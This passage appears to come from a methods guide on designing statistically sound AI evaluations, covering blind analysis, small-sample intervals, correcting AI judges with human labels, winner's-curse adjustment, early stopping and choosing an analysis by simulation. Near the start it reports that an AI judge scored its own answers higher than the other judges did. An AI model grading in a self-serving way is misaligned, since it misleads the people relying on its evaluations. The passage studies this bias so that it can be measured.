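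An AI judge might recognise its own style even when model names are hidden. In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues removed model names from what the judges saw and withheld the cost per token, which can identify a vendor. Two of the three judges were also models under test. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and for the scores the other judges gave its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own answers by 0.83 points out of 10, and Grok 4.5 favoured its own by 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall by 0.42 points, but both of the other judges put Claude Opus 5 first. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised its own writing, or it may prefer the kind of work it produces. Masking can't remove that preference, so a team should use judges unrelated to the models under test. It can also ask scorers to guess which model wrote each answer, and report how often they were right.

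Scoring instructions need checking as well. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), the AI judges didn't know which model had produced an answer, but their prompt included the human target score. The researchers rescored the same answers without that score in the prompt.

### When there is only one model

When a safety evaluation tests one model against a fixed limit, such as completing 5% of 200 attack tasks, a data manager cannot blind analysts by swapping model labels because there is no second model. Anyone who sees the pooled score knows the result.

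Particle physicists face the same problem when they measure one quantity. They worry about unconscious bias as well as deliberate manipulation, since a physicist may keep looking for errors until a result agrees with earlier ones and then stop. In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman describes a set of measurements whose close agreement would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. He calls this suspicious but draws no conclusion about any single measurement. Psychologist Robert MacCoun and Nobel-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other fields to adopt blind analysis in an essay covered by Stanford News (2015).

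In one method that Roodman describes, a program adds a secret constant to the result and may also flip its sign. The KTeV experiment developed its whole analysis this way and revealed the true value to its analysts one week before announcing it. An AI team could have a colleague add a secret number to the success rate. The analysts would see how far the rate moved when they changed the scoring rules, but not whether the true rate was above 5%.

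This disguise is easier to see through in an AI evaluation. Dropping timeouts that had counted as failures can only raise the success rate, so if the disguised score falls, the analysts know that the program flipped the sign. The colleague would also have to hide the confidence interval, because its width hints at the true success rate. With 200 independent tasks, the usual 95% interval extends about 3 points either way for a success rate of 5%, and about 7 points for a rate of 50%. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that physicists don't use secret offsets for significance tests, so the method suits estimating a success rate better than testing it against a limit.

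Physicists searching for rare events instead hide the part of the data where the events would appear. They usually hide a somewhat larger region than they need, so that they can adjust the boundaries of the smaller region without bias. An AI team could use a broad filter to set aside every run that might contain a successful attack. The analysts would use the other runs to find broken tools and decide how to treat timeouts. They should receive only a sample of those runs, because otherwise they could work out how many had been set aside.

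A simpler option is to develop the analysis on some of the items and apply it to the rest. If the team uses 40 of its 200 tasks for development, the final estimate rests on 160, which increases its standard error by about 12%. Roodman describes applying the finished method to all the data, but *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* says researchers must leave out the development data if they want to claim a fully blind analysis. The 40 tasks may also reveal too much. If the model completes 12 of them, the analysts can guess that it will exceed a 5% limit on the others. Roodman acknowledges that analysts may miss problems if they develop the method on too little data, but that using too much defeats the purpose of blinding.

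Finally, a colleague can mix artificial results into the real ones, without telling the analysts how many, and remove them when the analysis is done. For the attack tasks, these could be edited transcripts in which the attack succeeds or fails. Scorers and analysts could then work with complete transcripts without learning the real success rate, provided they couldn't tell which were artificial.

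## Listing candidate scoring methods, metrics and tests

Blinded analysts still need a list of methods to choose from, and every method on it must target the estimand the team has already written down. The cybersecurity team therefore can't list methods that drop the timeouts or replace average success with pass@10.

Many methods can still estimate the same thing. If the estimand is the share of answers that an expert would accept, the team could have experts grade every answer, have them grade a random sample, or combine a small expert sample with an AI judge. It could also calculate the interval and the P value in many ways. Statisticians have already tested many of these methods on simulated data, so the team can rule out those known to fail before it runs a simulation tailored to its own evaluation.

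### Intervals and tests for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that benchmarks for frontier models are often too small for this approximation. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, but some of its 23 categories contain fewer than three.

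For a success rate p̂ on N items, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). If a model gets 20 of 20 items right, the standard error is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Less obvious failures are more common. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, were also too narrow.

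They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate that is compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each true rate would imply. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

For 19 right out of 20, the Wilson interval is (0.950 + 0.096 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or 76.4% to 99.1%. For 20 out of 20, it is 83.9% to 100%. The choice of interval matters much less for the cybersecurity team's new model, which got 130 of 200 right. Its Wilson interval is 58.2% to 71.3%, and the usual one is 58.4% to 71.6%.

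The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this simulation because it assumes that all success rates are equally likely, which is also how the simulation drew them. It was therefore bound to do well on average. When Bowyer and colleagues reran their simulations with other distributions of success rates, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered no worse than the usual ones, and often better. The Wilson interval's good result is more convincing because that interval doesn't assume all success rates are equally likely.

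The Wilson interval assumes that items are independent. If the 200 questions were about 40 pieces of malware, with five questions on each, one error about a piece might make a model get all five wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for clustered questions still gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage, though it too matched the process that generated the data.

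Arawjo tested a wider range of methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Some of the data were invented, including difficult cases such as success rates of 2% and 98%. The rest were small random samples of real benchmark results, for which Arawjo treated the full benchmark's average as the true value. Each setting had 2,000 simulated datasets for intervals on one model, 300 for comparisons of two models, and 500 for tests comparing several.

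| Data | Recommended 95% interval | Recommended test |
|---|---|---|
| One model, pass or fail | Wilson | |
| One model, ratings or continuous scores | Logit-t | |
| Two models on the same items, pass or fail | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Two models on the same items, continuous scores | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Two models on the same items, ratings from 1 to 5 | Bayesian normal-inverse-gamma | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
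| Several models on the same items | Any of the paired intervals, with a Šidák correction | Romano–Wolf from 30 items, Shaffer below that |

Suppose two models answer 20 pass-or-fail items, and the new model alone is right on 4 while the old one alone is right on none. The test from the earlier example gives 4/√4 = 2 and a P value of 0.046, so the team would declare a difference. The McNemar test uses only the four items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, all four would favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives 0.0625, so the team would not declare a difference. The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of items. It runs from −2.3 to 38.6 points and includes zero, whereas the usual interval runs from 2.5 to 37.5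 and excludes it.

Most versions of the bootstrap did badly. In paired pass-or-fail comparisons on the invented data, the ordinary version had average coverage of 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100. A resample can only contain results already in the sample. If a model solves 2% of items, about 74% of 15-item samples contain no successes, and every resample of those samples scores zero. The real benchmark samples had fewer such extremes, and coverage on them rose from 83% with 15 items to 95.5% with 100. The bootstrap might therefore be adequate for a team with 100 ordinary items, but the alternatives are just as easy to use.

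The two papers disagree about how to analyze paired pass-or-fail data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' results, and found that every non-Bayesian method they tried did poorly on small benchmarks. They did not try the Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo compared with the Bayesian method on synthetic data.

| | Bonett–Price | Paired Bayesian |
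|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage in any setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |

Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because of its minimum coverage and its false positive rate. The choice is close, because both methods have false positive rates well below 5% and the Bayesian method detects more real differences. The minimum coverage figures each come from 300 simulated datasets, so the gap between them could be chance. Arawjo also finds that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which is a stronger objection to it. The cybersecurity team, with 200 items, has good reason to drop it, but a team with 50 could keep both methods on its list.

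Reliable intervals can be too wide to be useful when there are many comparisons. Arawjo ran eight prompts for a small model on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a team that had only those. The highest-scoring prompt in a draw was not the best one 43% of the time. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and the Šidák correction raises each interval's confidence level to about 99.8% so that all 28 intervals should contain their true differences in 95% of draws. With bootstrap intervals, at least one of the 28 still missed its true difference in about 90% of draws. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of draws, but they ruled out the worst prompt just 3% of the time, compared with 97% when there were 80 tickets.

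A confidence interval and a test can also give conflicting results on the same data. For pass-or-fail data, Arawjo chose the McNemar mid-p test over the slightly more powerful Wilcoxon test, partly because Wilcoxon conflicted with the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often. Analysts should state in the plan whether the interval or the test determines the conclusion.

### Many runs of the same items

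When a team runs each item many times, it often calculates an interval with the *plug-in bootstrap*. The team treats the observed success rate on each item as the true one, calculates the quantity it wants, and resamples the items. This method is unreliable for quantities that depend on rare successes. If a model fails every run on an item, the method estimates a success rate of zero for that item, although the model might solve it with more attempts. Resampling items doesn't correct this, because every resample contains the same underestimates.

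Ye tested the plug-in bootstrap in 135 simulated settings, with 250 to 4,000 items, 32 to 512 runs per item, and targets closely related to pass@20, pass@50 and pass@100. The benchmark's items were fixed, so the intervals did not have to account for sampling items from a wider population. Coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of the settings. The true number is probably higher, because the 15 to 30 simulated datasets per setting could reveal only large shortfalls. Ye also drew runs from a collection with 10,000 stored answers to each of several hundred maths problems. In the worst case from that collection, the intervals never contained the true value with 32 runs per problem, and contained it 70% of the time with 512.

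Ye's alternative considers every distribution of success rates across items that could plausibly have produced the observed counts, and reports the range of the target's values across them. A proof guarantees at least 95% coverage for a fixed set of items. Before running the main comparisons, Ye wrote down a rule for judging whether the intervals were narrow enough to compete with existing methods. Ye could call the new method narrower than a competitor only if its intervals were typically at most 0.90 times as wide at both 128 and 512 runs.

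| Competitor | Width ratio, 128 runs | Width ratio, 512 runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage band | 0.60 | 0.44 | New method narrower |
| AMARI, adjusted for three targets | 0.81 | 0.51 | New method narrower |
| AMARI, one target at a time | 0.98 | 0.63 | Claim fails |

AMARI is an existing method whose coverage is only approximate. The third claim failed, so the paper presents guaranteed coverage rather than narrow intervals as its main contribution, as the rule required. On the stored maths answers, the new method's intervals were typically wider than those of both versions of AMARI at 32 and 128 runs.

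The rule shows how a team might commit to a choice between methods and where such a commitment can be weak. Ye's file is time-stamped 14 November 2026, but it was an internal document, not a public registration. Ye had also seen earlier comparisons with AMARI. The wording was ambiguous too, because the file described the one-target comparison as being at 512 runs but applied the threshold at both 128 and 512. Ye chose the stricter reading, but the third claim would have passed under the more lenient one.

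### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes may favour one model. Arawjo recommends correcting for this with *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small sample of human grades to measure the judge's error. A team could use it to estimate what share of a model's 1,000 written answers experts would accept.

1. The judge grades all 1,000 answers.
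2. The team picks 100 of them at random, and experts grade those as well.
3. On these 100 answers, the judge passes 71 and the experts pass 64. The judge is therefore too generous by 7 points.
4. The judge passes 72% of the other 900. Subtracting 7 points gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

The interval has to allow for uncertainty in the correction. Suppose the experts rejected 9 answers that the judge had passed and accepted 2 that it had failed. The variance of the difference between expert and judge is then 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105. Adding the variance of the judge's own average gives a standard error of

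√(0.105/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/900),

or about 3.6 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 900 answers | 72% | 69.1% to 74.9% |
| Experts alone, 100 answers | 64% | 54.6% to 73.4% |
| Judge corrected by experts | 65% | 58.0% to 72.0% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is in the wrong place. The corrected interval is about a quarter narrower than the one from the experts alone. A refinement multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has little influence. In large samples, n human labels out of N answers are then worth about

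n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Here ρ² is about 0.58, so the 100 labels are worth about 208.

The correction is still needed when the judge agrees well with the humans. In Arawjo's simulations with uncorrected ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate peaked when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. A likely reason is that random error hides a judge's bias. If a judge gives extra credit for length and one model writes longer answers, the bias is more likely to produce a significant difference between the models when the judge is otherwise consistent than when it is erratic.

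With pass-or-fail grades, by contrast, higher agreement did reduce the risk of false positives, at least when agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. But a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores differed significantly between topics (P = 0.0002). Trained human raters had also graded every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.47). A researcher who checked the judges against 30 human-rated essays per topic would have found agreement conventionally called "substantial". Correcting the analysis with those human ratings raised the P value to 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the human-rated essays 300 times, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time.

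The correction works only if the team chooses the labelled answers at random and doesn't use them to improve the judge's prompt. To compare two models on the same items, experts have to grade both models' answers to each labelled item. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per model and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the judge adds so little that the team may as well use the human grades alone. Even at 0.4, with 30 human labels out of 300 answers, the judge adds only as much information as about 17 extra labels.

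### Reporting the best of several configurations

Teams often try several prompts or harness settings and report the highest score. That score is usually too high, even if every configuration was a legitimate choice. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 60%, and the team tries each on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 65% on average. Scores from the same items tend to err in the same direction, so the bias would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever model the team had tuned more.

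Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a correction named SIREN. It starts after the tuning is over, with a frozen shortlist of configurations and a set of items that the tuning didn't use. The team then takes these steps:

1. Split the items at random into two halves.
2. Score every configuration on the first half, and give higher weights to those that score better.
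3. Score every configuration on the second half, and average these scores using the weights from the first.
4. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

Each split therefore uses different items to determine the weights and to produce the score. To calculate an interval, the method randomly reweights the items 2,000 times, accounting for each item's effect on both the weights and the scores.

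Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets. The best score overstated the study's reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's average error was between −0.2 and +0.1 points. Across 44 cases using maths questions and random search, the best score correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 21, and SIREN's estimate did so in 42.

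This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value is what SIREN is designed to estimate. In the main experiments, a configuration that scored 10 points higher than another received only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. If one prompt is better than the others, part of the apparent bias in the best score is a real advantage.

A team that plans to use only its best prompt has a different estimand. It could choose the prompt on half of the items and report its score on the other half, which removes the bias but increases the standard error by about 41%. Averaging over several splits uses the data better, but the resulting intervals can be too narrow when the top configurations are nearly tied. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, coverage fell to 89.8%, while SIREN's gradual weighting kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%. The team therefore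 has to decide whether it is evaluating one chosen prompt or a mixture of good ones before it can list either method.

### Stopping early

Running a frontier agent or paying experts to grade its work can be expensive, so a team may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals to decide when to stop raises the false positive rate, which is why clinical trials restrict interim looks. With ten evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the overall rate is about 19%.

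Stopping once the interval is narrow enough also causes errors, because the width depends on the score. If a model's true success rate is 90%, it has a 35% chance of getting its first ten items right. The usual interval then has zero width, so a team waiting for a narrow interval would stop and report 100%.

*CELEUS* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops. It uses an *e-process*, which works like a series of bets against a proposed value of the true score. The bettor starts with 1 dollar and, before each item, stakes some of it on the result being above or below the proposed value. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains all the values against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 dollars. The 5% limit covers the whole series of bets, so the team can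 check the interval after every item.

The method is also meant to reduce the number of answers that need grading. A smaller model helps predict which answers are wrong, and answers are selected for grading more often when this prediction seems unreliable. The method then corrects for the uneven selection, much as prediction-powered inference corrects for an AI judge's errors.

In an artificial test, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method, missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped, although the intended maximum was 5%. The new method's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time. On three real benchmarks, the new method needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a standard e-process to reach an interval 5 points wide. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the typical number fell from 8,144 to 3,242.

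These savings may not carry over to small evaluations. The three benchmarks had between 68,000 and 128,000 items. To cover all items of the same kind, not just those in the benchmark, the method adds a margin that depends on the benchmark's total size. For 200 items, the margin is about 10.5 points in each direction, even after the team has graded them all. An interval 5 points wide would need more than 3,500 items. The method also requires the model under test to answer every item first, so it reduces only the grading. The cybersecurity team would do better to fix the number of items in advance, or to schedule one or two early looks with stricter thresholds, as clinical trials do.

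## Simulating the evaluation and selecting the analysis

A team can use published tests of statistical methods to shorten its list of candidates, but those tests can't show which of the remaining methods will work best on the team's own items. To find out, the team can generate artificial results like those it expects, apply every candidate to them, and choose one by a rule it wrote beforehand. Nance and colleagues propose the same procedure for medical studies, where the data come from patients rather than items.

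AI teams have one advantage over most medical researchers, because they can test older models on the same items before the evaluation starts. The team can study the results of these *pilot models* freely, as long as it sees nothing from the *model under test*, the one whose results it plans to analyse. If the evaluation will compare the new model with an older one, that older model can't be a pilot model, because the analysts shouldn't see its scores either.

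### The procedure

Before it simulates anything, the team writes down the estimand, the candidates, the scenarios, the performance measures and the selection rule. It then follows these steps:

```
LOAD pilot results: one row per pilot model, item and run

FOR each scenario (equal models, smallest gap that matters, ...):
    REPEAT 10,000 times:
        draw a set of items
        simulate runs of the old model and the model under test
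        FOR each candidate analysis:
            save its estimate, interval and P value
    FOR each candidate analysis:
        compare the saved results with the true gap in this scenario
        record false positives or power, bias, and coverage

DISCARD candidates that break the error limits in any scenario
IF none remain: follow the fallback in the rule
ELSE: choose the candidate with the most power; if tied, the simplest
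WRITE the choice, the code and the random seed into the SAP
```

The pilot results must include every run, not just each model's total score, and there should be at least two runs per item. With one run, a failed item could be one the model never solves or one it solves half the time. Two runs already help a lot. Zhou and colleagues used two runs on half of their programming problems to estimate the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in results that came from differences between problems. When checked against the other half, the estimate was off by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs.

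Each scenario is a set of assumptions about the models, the items and the scoring. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which introduces a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator, starts with simulations in which every item has one true label and all annotators label every item and make the same kinds of errors. Later simulations relax these assumptions to see whether the results still hold. An AI team could likewise start with independent runs and perfect scoring, then add timeouts on hard items or an AI judge that makes mistakes.

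The error limits need some tolerance. Suppose a test's actual false positive rate is exactly 5%. In a simulation with 10,000 repetitions, its measured rate will be above 5% about half the time, so a strict 5% limit would reject it about half the time. The standard error of the measured rate is about 0.22 percentage points. A limit of 5.5% would wrongly reject this test only about 1% of the time, and would still reject a test with an actual rate of 6% about 98% of the time.

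The team must also specify each candidate analysis precisely, because two versions of the same test can give different results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard, where two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 items. The difference was significant under the usual McNemar test (P = 0.049) but not under the exact version (P = 0.054).

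Simulation can also expose mistakes in sample-size calculations. In another of Kotawala's examples, a team needs 1,028 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 65% and 60%, when the two models' results on the same item have a correlation of 0.30. The team might instead multiply the answer from a standard calculator for unpaired data by one minus the correlation, which gives 515 items with three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala tried. Simulating the evaluation with 515 items would show that its power was only about 51%.

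### Three ways to simulate the results

The team can generate the artificial results in three main ways.

| Simulator | What comes from the pilot models | What the team invents | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of item difficulty | An average and a spread | Every item and every run | False positives, power, coverage |
| Resampled results with an added effect | Items and their results | The improvement | Power, coverage |
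| Labels swapped within items | Items and both models' results | Which model gets which results | False positives |

**A model of item difficulty** gives each artificial item its own chance of success, then simulates runs with that chance. A common choice is to draw the chances from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If the pilot model's average success rate is μ and the variance of its success rate across items is σ², then

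α + β = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, and α = μ(α + β).

Zhou and colleagues used this method to check several 95% intervals. They matched the Beta distribution to three of their models in turn and, for each model, generated 1,000 datasets of 99 problems with five runs per problem.

| Interval | Coverage for new problems | Coverage for the same 99 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 495 runs | 60–72% | nearly 100% |
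| Resample problems, then runs | 94.9–95.6% | 100% |
| Resample problems only | 93.5–94.8% | 100% |
| Treat the problems as fixed | 12–48% | 91–95% |

The pooled interval is too narrow for new problems and too wide for the fixed set, as it was on Zhou and colleagues' real data. Ye cites this finding in support of a separate method for fixed benchmarks. For new problems, Zhou and colleagues resampled both problems and runs. This counts some of the run-to-run noise twice, but in their simulations it widened the intervals by less than 5%. They matched the simulation to models whose scores they were reporting, so it checked their analysis but was not a blinded way to choose it. A team could instead run the same simulation with pilot models.

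Many distributions have the same average and spread, so this simulator can use the wrong one. In the 100-item benchmark from the discussion of estimands, a model never solves 40 items, always solves 40, and solves the other 20 half the time. The matching Beta distribution has α = β = 0.125. With five attempts per item, the model solves 59% of items at least once, and the Beta distribution predicts 60%. With 100 attempts, the model solves 60%, but the Beta distribution predicts 73% because it replaces many of the impossible items with very hard ones. Five pilot runs per item could hardly distinguish the two distributions. The Beta distribution might therefore be adequate for average success but misleading for pass@100.

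**Resampling pilot results** lets the team simulate data without choosing a distribution. The team draws items at random from the pilot data, keeping all the results for an item together, and then adds an improvement of known size. For example, if a pilot model fails half of its runs, the team can simulate a model that is 5 points better by turning each failure into a success with a probability of 10%.

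Kotawala resampled items from real leaderboard results to check a formula for the number of items needed to reach 80% power. In 1,000 resamples for each of three pairs of models, the recommended number gave a measured power within about 3 percentage points of that target. Power was too low with 20% fewer items and higher than necessary with 20% more.

Resampling can't create results that the pilot models never produced. If a pilot model failed an item on all five runs, it will fail that item in every resample unless the added improvement changes the result. The team also has to decide which items the new model will improve on, and it can't learn this from the older models' results.

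**Swapping labels** creates data with no true difference between two models. Such data is otherwise hard to obtain because, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any two real systems probably differ at least slightly. That paper used data from an artificial distribution to check for false positives. A team can also use real results from two pilot models that answered the same items. For each item, the team tosses a coin and swaps the two models' results if it lands heads.

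The swapped data keep the real mix of easy and hard items and the tendency of both models to fail the same ones. If each model has five runs on an item, the team should swap all five together, because swapping them one at a time would shrink the differences between the models on that item. As with the shuffled clinics in the HIV trial, the team can't estimate power from swapped data unless it also adds an artificial effect.

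### A worked example with 100 items

The following invented example uses the same 100-item benchmark and five runs per item. Its figures come from normal approximations, which a simulation should closely match. The model's true success rate is 50%, and the "middle" items are the 20 that it solves half the time.

The standard error was 1.0 point for these 100 items and 4.58 points for new ones. Pooling all 500 runs gave a standard error of 2.24 points, so the pooled 95% interval extends 4.38 points either way. That is less than one true standard error for new items, so the interval contains the true rate for new items only about 66% of the time.

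Now the team wants to compare this model with a second one, which solves the 20 middle items 75% of the time and is otherwise identical. Its true success rate is 55%, a gap of 5 points. The team wants to know about new items and considers three candidates:

- **Paired test:** both models answer the same 100 items, and the team tests whether the average difference per item is zero.
- **Unpaired test:** each model answers its own 100 items, and the team compares the two averages.
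- **Pooled test:** each model answers its own 100 items, and the team treats all its runs as independent.

For the paired test, the variance of the difference per item has two parts. The true difference is 0.25 on a fifth of the items and zero on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.2 × 0.25² − 0.05², or 0.01. Having only five runs per model adds 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.1875)/5, or 0.0175. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(0.0275/100), or 1.66 points. The unpaired test's standard error includes all the variation between easy and hard items in both samples, so it is √((0.2100 + 0.2175)/100), or 6.54 points.

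| Candidate | False positives when the models are equal | Power to detect the 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | 34% | 47% |
| Unpaired test | 5% | 12% |
| Paired test | 5% | 85% |

The team's rule is to discard any candidate test with too many false positives and choose the most powerful of the rest. The team therefore drops the pooled test, which would otherwise have looked much better than the unpaired test, and picks the paired test.

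The 12% figure assumes that the two models answer separate sets of items. If the team gave both models the same 100 items but still used the unpaired test, it would need an observed gap of about 13 points to declare a difference. With shared items, the observed gap would vary so little around 5 points that it would almost never reach 13, so the power would be close to zero.

Pairing helps less on most real benchmarks than in this example. The unpaired test here needs about 16 times as many items per model as the paired one to reach the same power, or about 5 times as many with only one run per item. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found a typical ratio of 2.15, ranging from 1.33 to 5.39. The example is unusually favourable to pairing because the invented models get the same result on most items.

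The power also depends on where the second model improves. If the 5-point gain comes from turning a tenth of all failed runs into successes, the paired test has 83% power. If it comes from five items that the first model never solves and the second always does, the power falls to 49%, because the result depends heavily on how many such items are in the sample. The unpaired test has only about 12% power in both cases. The team can therefore be fairly confident in choosing the paired test, but much less confident that 100 items are enough.

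### Adding a biased judge

The calculations so far assume perfect scoring. Suppose instead that both models have a true success rate of 50%, but an AI judge favours the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, the judge adds exactly 4 points to that model's average and no noise.

When the models are equal, the paired test has a standard error of 1.41 points, so the judge's 4-point bias is 2.8 standard errors. The test declares a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so it finds a false difference about 81% of the time. The unpaired test has a standard error of 6.48 points and finds a false difference about 9% of the time.

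A real judge's bias would be less regular. If the judge instead passed a random 8% of the second model's wrong answers, it would still add 4 points on average, but with some noise. The paired test would then find a false difference about 68% of the time, and the unpaired test about 10%.

The selection rule favored precision, but the only errors the team had simulated were random variation in items and runs. The paired test removes most of that variation, so it also detects small systematic errors unrelated to the models' abilities. Collecting more data makes these false differences more likely to be detected. With 400 items, the paired test would nearly always find one, and the unpaired test would find one about 23% of the time.

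This doesn't make the unpaired test a better choice. It gives fewer false alarms because it rarely detects anything, including the real 5-point gap.

None of the three simulators would have revealed the judge's bias unless the team had thought of it. A model of item difficulty contains only the errors that the team builds in. Resampling treats the judge's scores as correct. Swapping labels cancels the bias, because each model then has an equal chance of receiving the judge's extra points on every item, so the paired test would pass that check with a false positive rate of about 5%.

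The team could add a scenario in which the models are equal and the judge is biased by 4 points. Both tests would then exceed the 5% limit, and the team would need its fallback. It could have experts grade a random sample of answers and correct the judge's scores. It could also declare a difference only if the gap is significantly larger than 4 points, but if the judge turned out to be unbiased, the paired test would detect a real 5-point gap only about 9% of the time.

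The choice of test also depends on the size of the simulated bias. If a team simulated a bias of half a point, the paired test's false positive rate would rise only to about 6%, and the team might reasonably keep the test. A team therefore needs some evidence of how biased its judge could be, such as a comparison of the judge's grades with expert grades on the pilot models' answers.

### When no candidate passes

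In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested their analysis on artificial data first. They studied whether separately trained AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. One of their measures was *neighbour overlap*. For each image, they found the other images closest to it in each model's internal representation, and counted how many the two models had in common. They had derived a law for how this overlap should change as the set of images grows, and planned to test its predictions on up to 16,384 photographs.

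Their plan required the measurement code to pass six checks on artificial data with known answers before they analysed any real data. The code passed four. In one failed check, a curve-fitting method explained 99.78% of the variation in data that followed an exact curve, but the plan required 99.9%. In the other, the estimator they needed for the law's predictions was off by up to 0.057 when measuring the overlap in the artificial data, but the tolerance was 0.02.

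Shi and colleagues amended the plan before opening the photograph data. For the curve-fitting check, they switched to measuring the fit on the same data they had used to fit the curve. This standard is easier to meet, and the method then passed. For the other check, they replaced an approximation in the estimator and allowed themselves to choose again from at most four estimators they had listed in advance.

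Before using an estimator on the photographs, Shi and colleagues required it to predict artificial data better than two simple baselines. One baseline assumed the overlap never changes, and the other used a straight-line relationship with random noise. Every estimator failed, so they didn't run the planned test. They reported the overlaps on the photographs as measurements and described the law's predictions as unvalidated.

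They acknowledge a flaw in the requirement. In three of the four comparisons, the artificial data came exactly or approximately from one of the baselines. The estimators had to beat a method that described the data almost perfectly, so their failure doesn't show that the law is wrong. An AI team would make the same mistake if it simulated data from a model that one of its candidate analyses assumes.

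The caution still seems justified. In an informal comparison on the photographs, the law correctly predicted whether the overlap would fall or stay flat for all 29 pairs of models, while the two baselines were right for 4 and 25. But for pairs of one vision model and one language model, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.86, compared with 2.26 for assuming no change.

Shi and colleagues had analysed a different set of real data before they recorded the amendment, although their plan required all the checks to pass first. They list this as a deviation and note that the earlier analysis didn't depend on either of the failed checks.

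### A ranking study with real answers and simulated preferences

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation much closer to an ordinary AI evaluation. Some websites rank models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. These sites often show the leading models more than the others, to settle the top of the ranking sooner. Collecting human preferences is expensive, so a site's operators may also want to use an AI judge.

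Sargent and colleagues built the simulation from about 64,000 real prompts, real answers from ten models, and the average of real scores from ten AI judges. Only the human preferences were artificial. A separate AI model scored each answer, and the simulated person preferred the answer with the higher score, or declared a tie if the scores were close. Because this gave a preference for every pair of answers to every prompt, they could calculate the true ranking.

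In each of 1,000 trials, each method was applied to 10,000 simulated human comparisons, and the methods that use the judge also used its scores on 30,000 other prompts. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true difference between two models, for the pair with the lowest coverage out of 45. *Weighted* methods give more weight to comparisons that the site was unlikely to show.

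| Method | Site shows pairs almost evenly | Site favours the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | 0% | 0% |
| Humans only, unweighted | 88% | 40% |
| Humans only, weighted | 88% | 88% |
| Judge corrected by humans, unweighted (PPI++) | 86% | 0% |
| Judge corrected by humans, weighted (PP-Rank) | 87% | 88% |

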